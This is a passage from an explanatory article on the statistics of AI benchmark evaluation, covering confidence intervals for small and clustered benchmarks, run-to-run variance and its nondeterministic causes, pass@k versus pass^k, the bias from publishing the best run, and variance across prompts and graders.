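
Clustered methods also need a reasonable number of clusters. One such method is a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, much as METR's resamples whole families of tasks. With ten templates, Qiu's 95% intervals from this method contained the right value 85% of the time. They contained it 53% of the time for 40 SWE-bench tasks drawn from two software repositories, and never for 40 tasks from a single repository, because one repository provides no information about how much repositories differ.

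Qiu estimates $\rho$ from other results, such as earlier models' scores on the same benchmark, and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples from both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier submissions were nearly as useful as results from ten. But $\rho$ varies from model to model, so a value estimated from other results only approximates a new model's $\rho$.

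An evaluator should cluster questions by whatever would change in a new version of the benchmark, such as the passages or templates. The coding, science and misuse slices of the fictional benchmark shouldn't count as clusters, because a new version would contain the same three slices in the same proportions. Qiu illustrates this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems grouped by subject and difficulty. The ordinary interval covered the right value only 58% of the time when each sample used a random selection of these groups, but 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of groups.

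### Small benchmarks

The normal approximation fails on small benchmarks, most obviously when a model gets every item right. If a model solves all 30 items, then $\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$ is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 30 successes don't rule out failures on other items.

For a score of 27 out of 30, the standard error is 5.5 points and the interval runs from 79.3% to 100.7%, even though no score can exceed 100%. The formula uses the observed score to estimate how much scores vary, and this estimate is too small when the score is near 100%.

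The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating the standard error at each possible true accuracy $p$ instead. It contains every $p$ that satisfies

$$|\bar{x} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With $z = 1.96$, they are

$$\frac{\bar{x} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

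For a score of 27 out of 30, or 90%, the interval runs from 74.4% to 96.5%. If the true accuracy were 74.4%, the standard error would be 8.0 points, and the observed 90% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true accuracy.

A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each accuracy was before the test. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, after $k$ successes in $n$ attempts the accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + k$ and $1 + n - k$. The middle 95% of that distribution is the 95% credible interval.

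| Method | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 79.3% to 100.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 74.4% to 96.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 74.2% to 96.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 73.5% to 97.9% | 88.4% to 100% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy is, and is usually wider than it needs to be.

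If a model's true accuracy is 90% and an evaluator tests it on 30 random items, the normal interval contains the true accuracy only 81% of the time. It misses whenever the model solves 29 or 30 items, which happens in 18% of tests. The Wilson interval contains the true accuracy about 97% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested the methods more generally on simulated benchmarks, for which the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, generated 200 data sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for every accuracy, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true value. On the smaller data sets, the normal approximation and bootstrap intervals contained it far less often than the nominal confidence level implies. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to that level at every size.

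They also simulated items in clusters of five. Intervals based on ordinary or clustered standard errors did not have the right coverage on small data sets. Only a Bayesian model had the right coverage at every size. It gives each cluster its own success rate, which varies around the tested model's overall accuracy.

The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same distributions that those methods assume. They therefore repeated the tests with true accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals for independent items became too wide on the smallest data sets, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of items grew. Their coverage was still generally no worse than that of the normal approximation.

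Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached similar conclusions, partly with real data. Arawjo drew small samples from large benchmarks and checked whether the intervals contained the score on the full benchmark. For benchmarks of 15 to 100 items marked right or wrong, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals, which missed the true score too often in nearly every case. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

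Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for any benchmark with fewer than a few hundred items. These intervals are just as easy to compute and have no drawback on a large benchmark. Model A's Wilson interval, for example, is 69.1% to 74.7%, almost the same as before. The advice also applies when an evaluator reports a large benchmark's results by category, since each category may have very few items. FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, had about 300 problems in 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues wrote, and some categories had fewer than three problems.

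### NIST's two accuracies

The intervals so far have been for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of items. An interval for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on only the items in the benchmark, can be much narrower because repeating the evaluation would use the same items.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example. Suppose a model always solves half the items in a benchmark and never solves the other half. It will score exactly 50% every time, so its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty. With 1,000 items, the binomial formula would still give a standard error of 1.6 points. That figure is reasonable for generalized accuracy, since another 1,000 items might contain more or fewer that the model can solve.

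Real benchmarks can come fairly close to this extreme. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five attempts at a problem or failed all five for about 80% of the problems. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, and the width of its 95% interval depended heavily on the target:

| Interval for GPT-4.1's score | Width |
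|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy (these 99 problems) | 4.1 points |
| All 495 attempts treated as independent items | 8.6 points |
| Generalized accuracy (new problems of the same kind) | 18.2 points |

An evaluator might choose the middle method because 495 attempts look like 495 observations. Its interval was about twice the correct width for benchmark accuracy and about half the correct width for generalized accuracy, both for GPT-4.1 and for the typical model in the study.

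NIST's AI 800-3, the February 2026 report that defined the two accuracies, analyzes 22 leading models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). *New Report*, NIST's summary, compares several ways of calculating the intervals on GPQA-Diamond.

The simplest method, the ordinary standard error, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. This interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes question variance, which doesn't apply when the questions are fixed. To calculate a valid interval for benchmark accuracy, the evaluator needs several runs to separate run variance from question variance. More runs also narrow the interval for generalized accuracy, but they can't remove the variance from the choice of questions. Model A has completed only one run, so its evaluator can't calculate the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy.

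NIST's third method is a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), which analyses all the tested models' marks together. In a simple version, model $m$ has capability $C_m$, item $i$ has difficulty $D_i$, and the chance of a right answer is

$$p_{mi} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_m - D_i)}}, \qquad D_i \sim N(0, \tau^2).$$

The first part resembles the formula behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, with single items in place of whole benchmarks. The second part describes the population of items, whose difficulties follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. The word "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed capabilities and randomly drawn difficulties. A model's generalized accuracy is its average chance of success over that whole distribution,

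$$\int \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_m - D)}}\, f(D)\, dD,$$

where $f$ is the density of the difficulties. The calculation therefore includes items that aren't in the benchmark.

On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to the other methods, but narrower intervals. It also estimated the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models. These estimates can help evaluators find faulty questions, because an unexpectedly difficult question may have a wrong answer key.

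The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and that an item that is hard for one model is hard for all. The second assumption fails when models have different strengths, as it does for Epoch AI's index. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and that the gain in precision holds when the GLMM is well specified. Arawjo points out that NIST's analysis covers only right-or-wrong marks, and NIST accepts that very small benchmarks limit what methods of this kind can do.

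A GLMM is probably most useful to an organisation that runs many models on the same items. Someone who tests one model once has too little data to fit a GLMM and would do better with a Wilson interval. With either method, NIST wants evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and what they have assumed.

Ye suggests estimating benchmark accuracy when reporting results on a published benchmark or auditing a fixed collection of items, and generalized accuracy when the items stand in for a wider set of tasks.

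### Items that nobody drew at random

Benchmark items are rarely a random sample of any wider population, which is an objection to all intervals for generalized accuracy. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent public problems from a programming website and dropped one because of missing data. They acknowledge that they took all the problems from one short period rather than a random draw, and call the wider population "an idealisation". Other benchmarks are further from random. Artificial Analysis dropped the CritPt problems that leading models had already solved, so the remaining 40 were deliberately unrepresentative.

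One reply is to define the population by the process that produced the items. The interval then describes how much the score might have varied if the same people had written and filtered another set of items in the same way. A developer deciding whether to trust a small benchmark needs to know this. But most users want to know how the model will handle their own requests, which didn't come from that process.

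For those users, the error has two parts. If the benchmark's items are on average easier or harder than the user's requests, the score has a bias, and the typical size of the total error is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \text{bias}^2}.$$

Adding items reduces only the sampling error. If Model A's benchmark is five points too easy, the typical error is 5.2 points with 1,000 items and 5.0 with 100,000. The larger benchmark's interval would be less than 0.6 points wide and would almost certainly miss the true score.

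Qiu found a selection effect of about this size when choosing SWE-bench tasks by first picking repositories with equal probability, although some repositories contribute far more tasks than others. The average score on the chosen tasks was three to four points below the score on the full benchmark. Drawing more samples in the same way would not have removed the difference, and no standard error would have measured it.

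Another response is to report only accuracy on the benchmark and make no claim about a wider population of questions. The resulting interval is easier to defend but less useful, and readers who see a narrow range may wrongly assume that it applies to their own work.

Sampling is genuinely random when the evaluator does it. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat the benchmark itself as the population and estimate the score on all its items from a subset, to save money. With simple random sampling of $n$ items from $N$, the standard error becomes

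$$\text{SE} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}.$$

If Model A's evaluator had run only 250 of the 1,000 items and found the same 72%, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and it would shrink to zero as the number of items run approached 1,000. This assumes that the model always earns the same mark on a given item. Wu and colleagues use earlier models' results to choose items, and match the precision of random sampling with as little as a fifth of the queries. These intervals can be computed without imagining a larger population of questions, but they apply only to the score on the full benchmark.

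For generalized accuracy, it seems best to treat the usual interval as a minimum, since the real uncertainty may be much larger if the items are unlike the intended use. A better estimate for a particular use requires a sample from that use, such as a few hundred real requests drawn at random from a company's records. An interval from 300 such requests would be wider than Model A's, but it would apply to the requests the company actually receives.

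### The uncertainty of a weighted total

The standard error of 1.4 points applies to Model A's item-weighted average. Other weights give different standard errors, because they change how much the chance selection of questions in each slice affects the average.

Multiplying a slice's score by its weight $w_k$ multiplies the variance by $w_k^2$. If the evaluator chose the items in each slice independently, the variances add up, so

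$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\, \text{SE}_k^2}.$$

The table applies this to Model A. The last two columns show how much each slice contributes to the variance of the total, in squared percentage points.

| Slice | Items | Standard error of slice | Contribution, item weights | Contribution, equal slice weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Science | 300 | 2.8 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
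| Cyber-misuse requests refused | 100 | 4.9 | 0.24 | 2.67 |
| **Variance of total** | | | 1.92 | 3.85 |
| **Standard error of total** | | | **1.4** | **2.0** |

Equal slice weights raise the standard error from 1.4 points to 2.0. The 100 misuse requests then account for 69% of the variance, compared with 13% under item weights. The weights for a public chatbot, which give refusals half the total weight, result in a standard error of 2.6 points. Giving a small slice a large weight because it matters most also makes the total score less precise.

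The formula also shows where new items would help most. Under equal slice weights, adding 100 misuse requests would reduce the standard error from 2.0 points to about 1.6, while adding 100 coding items would barely change it.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows the same effect on a larger scale. Eight of its components, with 80% of the weight, have a known number of items. If a model scored about 50% on each, where right-or-wrong marks vary most, these components alone would give the index a standard error of about 1.5 points for a single run. The five tests with 132 items or fewer would contribute more than 98% of that variance, although the other three contain 4,657 of the 5,165 items. The top two models in October were one point apart, but judging that gap requires the paired differences between their scores.

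Slices aren't always independent. For example, the templates in GSM-Symbolic's three difficulty levels all come from the same 100 original questions. A model that struggles with one of these questions may do badly on it at every level, so adding the levels' variances would understate the uncertainty. The evaluator should instead cluster by original question across the whole benchmark.

The normal approximation can also fail here. If a model solves all 20 items in a slice, the slice's estimated standard error is zero, so the slice adds nothing to the uncertainty of the total, whatever its weight. A Bayesian calculation avoids this. The evaluator draws an accuracy for each slice from its Beta distribution, computes the weighted total, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the totals.

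## Variation between repeated runs

If Model A's evaluator ran the same 1,000 items a second time, some of the item scores would change. On long tasks the changes can be large. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work that spans several business applications, and one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

### Why the same model gives different answers

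A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A lower temperature makes the draw favour the most likely tokens more strongly. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory every run is identical.

In practice, repeated runs differ even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at this setting produced 80 different replies. The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

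A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which an evaluator usually can't see or control. When the lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Tiny rounding differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a model giving "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead. They ran four small models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had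 a standard deviation across the 12 combinations of 9.15 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers.

Some evaluators fix the seed of the random-number generator to make runs repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this controls only the random draw and leaves the numerical differences in place. A fixed seed also doesn't make a score more accurate, because the evaluator gets the same lucky or unlucky draw every time.

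Agents amplify small differences between runs, since each step depends on all the earlier ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, so it failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

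Two runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory (the full record of what the agent wrote and what its tools returned). For one agent, the median point of divergence was token 5 at its normal temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Differences in tool timing can add further variation, as can the memory limits and crashes discussed earlier.

### How much scores vary

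Bjarnason and colleagues measured run variance on SWE-bench Verified with three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

| Model and scaffold | Mean score, normal temperature | Standard deviation | Mean score, temperature 0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 16.4% | 1.2 |
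| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 22.3% | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 19.2% | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 63.8% | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 35.4% | 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its normal temperature. Someone who ran it once before and once after changing the scaffold could easily have seen a three-point improvement entirely by chance.

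These models are fairly weak by current standards, and stronger ones may vary less between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. The agent fully solved 42 tasks in every run and six in none. It solved each of the remaining two in four of the five runs. The score still had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, because each task is worth two points and both failures fell in the same run.

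Other agents have many more borderline tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), the mid-range model GLM-5.1 attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed 15 of them on all five attempts, failed one on all five, and had mixed results on the other 16.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model solves item $i$ with probability $p_i$. Its mark on that item varies from run to run with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest when $p_i$ is one half and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The probabilities themselves also vary from item to item. By the *law of total variance*, the variance of a mark on a randomly chosen item is the sum of the two parts:

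$$\text{Var}(x) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{question variance}} + \underbrace{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{run variance}}.$$

If the model attempts each item $K$ times and the evaluator averages the marks, the second part shrinks to $1/K$ of its size and the first stays the same. With $n$ independent items, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)}.$$

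For right-or-wrong marks with mean $\mu$, the two parts always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$. Model A's standard error of 1.4 points, which came from a single run, therefore already includes run variance, but it doesn't show how much of the total is run variance.

Two fictional models show the extremes. Model D, like the model in Ye's example, always solves the same half of the tasks, so all of its variance is question variance. Model E solves every task half the time, so all of its variance is run variance. A single run gives both models the same standard error. Averaging five runs would cut Model E's standard error by more than half but leave Model D's unchanged.

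### The limit on what repetition buys

Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The question variance is then 1/12, and the run variance, which is the average of $p - p^2$, is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for a benchmark of 1,000 items.

| Attempts per item | Question variance | Run variance | Total | Reduction in variance | Standard error |
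|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 | | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 | one third | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 | one half | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.111 | five ninths | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 | two thirds | 0.91 |

Extra attempts can cut the variance by at most two thirds, which narrows the confidence interval by at most 42%. Going from two attempts to four achieves much less than going from one to two.

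Real benchmarks may leave less room for improvement than Miller's example. Zhou and colleagues estimated both parts of the variance from their five runs of 16 models on 99 programming problems. They define a ceiling, the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance:

$$\frac{\text{variance with one run}}{\text{variance with unlimited runs}} = 1 + \frac{\text{run variance}}{\text{question variance}}.$$

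In Miller's example, repeating runs can reduce the variance of a score by at most a factor of 3. Among the 14 models that Zhou and colleagues ran under comparable settings, the median limit was 1.34 and the highest was 1.71. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the median model's interval by 14% and the most variable model's by 23%.

How much repeated runs can narrow the interval depends mainly on how many items the model solves in some runs but not others. Miller's example has many such items, but the average model solved most of the programming problems either every time or never. Only two of GPT-6 Astra's 50 results on the desktop tasks varied, so repetition could narrow the interval by less than 4%.

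Repeated runs could narrow the interval more for some weaker agents. DeepSWE's standard deviation of 1.5 points with R2E-Gym implies that about half of its variance was run variance, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by nearly 30%. This figure is rough because ten runs give an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and they caution that their ceilings may not hold at the higher temperatures many evaluators use.

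The ceiling applies only to generalized accuracy, since more runs can make the interval for benchmark accuracy as narrow as the evaluator likes. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) add that more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### How many runs to make

Two or three runs are enough for a usable estimate of the split. With two runs, an item with success probability $p$ gets different marks with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the run variance is half the share of items whose marks change.

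Suppose Model A completes a second run and again gets 720 items right, but 120 items are marked differently from the first run. The run variance is 0.06. The total variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202, which leaves about 0.142 for question variance, so the ceiling is 0.202 / 0.142 = 1.42.

| Standard error for Model A | One run | Two runs | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
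| Benchmark accuracy | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |

With two runs, the interval for benchmark accuracy is 72.0% plus or minus 1.1 points. The interval for generalized accuracy hardly narrows with more runs, and most of the possible narrowing occurs by the fifth run.

If the evaluator can also write new items, the choice depends on cost. Zhou and colleagues calculate the number of runs per item that gives the most precise estimate of generalized accuracy for a fixed budget:

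$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{run variance}}{\text{question variance}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new item}}{\text{cost of one attempt}}}.$$

If new items cost nothing, the best plan is one attempt at each of as many items as possible. If writing and checking an item costs as much as 50 attempts, the formula gives about five attempts per item for Model A. The exact number isn't critical. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a plan of five attempts per item that was optimal under the assumed costs would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best possible if items turned out to be ten times more expensive, and 9% wider if they turned out to be ten times cheaper.

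Detecting a small change to an agent takes more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues treat the 500 SWE-bench tasks as fixed and ask how many runs of each version an evaluator needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. If the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer is

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of two points takes 9 runs of each version, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36. Few teams can afford 36 runs of an agent benchmark, so many claims of one-point improvements probably lack enough evidence. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that repetition can help more in comparisons because pairing the results item by item removes much of the question variance.

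### Lowering the temperature

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce run variance. To see why, suppose a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and its chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets a question right every time if that chance was above one half and wrong every time otherwise.

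| | Question variance | Run variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Temperature 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The total variance hasn't changed, so the score from a single run is no more precise than before. Lowering the temperature has only moved variance that repeated runs could have reduced into the question variance, which they can't reduce. As a result, the smallest variance the evaluator can reach by repeating runs has tripled.

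The temperature can also change the score. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, its accuracy is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. Real agents can instead score lower at temperature 0. DeepSWE fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% with the other, while Devstral-2 barely changed. Testing DeepSWE at temperature 0 would have badly underestimated its performance at its recommended setting. Temperature 0 also didn't reduce the standard deviation of the scores for any of the six agents.

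When a model answers a question in a single token, the evaluator can use the probability of the right answer as the score. One pass through the items then gives the same precision as unlimited runs. This doesn't work for models that reason before they answer. Yuan and colleagues recommend testing those models with several runs at a normal temperature, or using 32-bit numbers if the evaluator wants a single run at temperature 0.

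### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Models D and E both have a pass@1 of 50%, but they would be useful for very different things. Two further measures tell them apart: pass@k, which needs only one success in $k$ attempts, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ succeed. If the attempts are independent, a task with success probability $p$ contributes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

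Model D's results never change, so both measures stay at 50% regardless of the number of attempts. On each task, Model E has a 0.5⁵ chance, or about 3%, of failing all five attempts and the same chance of succeeding on all five. Its pass@5 is therefore 97% and its pass^5 is 3%. The table lists these figures alongside those of three real agents.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D (fictional) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
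| Model E (fictional) | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE with R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

Raising the average score to the power $k$ is the wrong way to calculate pass^k. It would give 3% for both Model D and Model E. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when success probabilities vary, the true pass^k is at least as high as the value this method gives.

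Raising each task's observed success rate to the power $k$ introduces a smaller error, because a rate from a few runs is itself uncertain. The standard method instead counts groups of attempts. If a task has $c$ successes in $m$ runs, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $m$. With three successes in four runs, for example, there are six possible pairs of runs. All six contain at least one success and three contain two, so the task contributes 100% to pass@2 and 50% to pass^2.

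Some real pairs of models are much like D and E. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times. Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same pass@1, at 57.4% and 58.3%. But Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts at 46.9% of the tasks, while Kimi did so at only 17.6%, though it solved 93.9% at least once. Someone who wants to automate refunds would probably strongly prefer Astra, but pass@1 alone would give them almost no reason to.

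pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate five patches and keep the one that passes. A customer who gets five different answers about a refund has no such test, and an agent may already have changed the customer's account on the failed attempts. pass^k suits work like this, where the same kind of request keeps coming back and has to go right every time.

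The choice also matters for misuse requests, because someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. Model B refused 90 of the 100 requests in its single run. From that run alone, we can't tell whether it always complies with the same ten requests or has a 10% chance of complying with any request. In the first case, repeating any of the other 90 requests would never work. In the second, ten attempts at any request would get at least one harmful answer 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

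### Publishing the best run

An evaluator who makes several runs and publishes only the best one overstates the model's performance. Run scores are roughly normally distributed: Bjarnason and colleagues found no significant departure from a normal distribution in 11 of their 12 groups of ten. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs therefore overstates the score by

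$$1.163 \times 1.5 \approx 1.7 \text{ points}.$$

The best of two runs overstates an agent's mean score by 0.8 points on average, and the best of ten overstates it by 2.3. If two developers tested the same agent and only one published the best of five runs, that developer would appear to be ahead by more than many of the improvements that papers report. A confidence interval drawn around the best run would also be centred too high.

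This bias is separate from the difference between pass@1 and pass@5. The best run is one complete attempt at the benchmark, while pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts solves it. On 500 tasks, the best of five runs by Model E would score about 52.6% on average, far below its pass@5 of 97%. A developer who labelled either number "accuracy" would mislead readers, much more so with pass@5.

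Publishing the median result instead of the best removes most of the upward bias but can still distort comparisons. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents speed up whole applications, runs each task three times and uses the median result for the published score. GLM-5.2 averaged 17.8% over the three rounds and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 20.7%, but their published scores were 19.9% and 19.1%, which reverses their order. Averaging all the runs avoids this problem and uses all the data. The evaluator should also fix the number of runs in advance, because rerunning a benchmark until the score looks good is another way of publishing the best run.

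## Variation between prompts, graders and interfaces

None of the intervals so far include setup variance, the change in Model A's score that another prompt, grader, harness or interface would cause.

The wording of a prompt affects a score in two ways. It changes the probabilities from which the model draws each token, so an unsure model may answer differently. It also changes the form of the reply, and a grading program that looks for "C" may miss a correct answer written as a full sentence. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that labelling the options with numbers instead of letters in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

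Graders differ in how strict they are and in how they read borderline replies. An interface such as a chatbot's website can add hidden instructions and other processing between the user and the model.

### Why more items don't help

An evaluator normally uses one prompt template for the whole benchmark. If that template costs Model A two points, it costs two points whether there are 1,000 items or 100,000. Suppose the evaluator uses $N$ items and $V$ prompts, and makes $R$ runs of every combination. The variance of the average score is then

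$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}.$$

The third term covers variation from prompts that help on some items and hurt on others. The second term is the only one without $N$, so it can be reduced only by adding more prompts.

If scores under different prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, a score from a single prompt has a margin of error of at least ±1.96 × 2 = ±3.9 points, however many items there are. Averaging over ten prompts reduces this minimum to ±1.96 × 2 / √10 = ±1.2 points. The table adds Model A's question and run variance, estimated earlier from two runs, and ignores the third term.

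| Design | 95% margin for Model A |
|---|---|
| One prompt, 1,000 items | ±4.8 |
| One prompt, unlimited items | ±3.9 |
| Ten prompts, each on a different 100 items | ±3.0 |
| Ten prompts, each on all 1,000 items | ±2.7 |
| Ten prompts, unlimited items | ±1.2 |

The third design gives each item one attempt, so it needs no more calls to the model than the first. It achieves most of the improvement of the fourth design with a tenth of the calls. An evaluator who can run the benchmark only once should probably assign prompts to items at random.

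Leaving out the second term makes intervals misleading on large benchmarks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this on 4,676 match-ups from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Three models graded each match-up under five wordings of the grading instructions. Messing then checked how often an ordinary 95% interval from one grader and one wording contained the average over all 15 combinations. Coverage was reasonable with 100 match-ups but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around a score that differed from that average.

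### Estimating the prompt term

The evaluator first has to decide which prompts count as versions of the same test. Messing requires the prompts to have the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. Messing left out one of the five prompts written for MMLU because it failed this requirement. It didn't ask for a letter, so many replies hit the length limit before giving an answer. Including it and marking the unfinished replies wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

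Next, the evaluator needs a varied sample of prompts. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) had three language models each write 15 prompts per task, then checked the prompts by hand and removed near-duplicates, which left 38 to 45 per task. Prompts written by models may be less varied than prompts written by people, so a company with records of real requests would do better to sample from those records.

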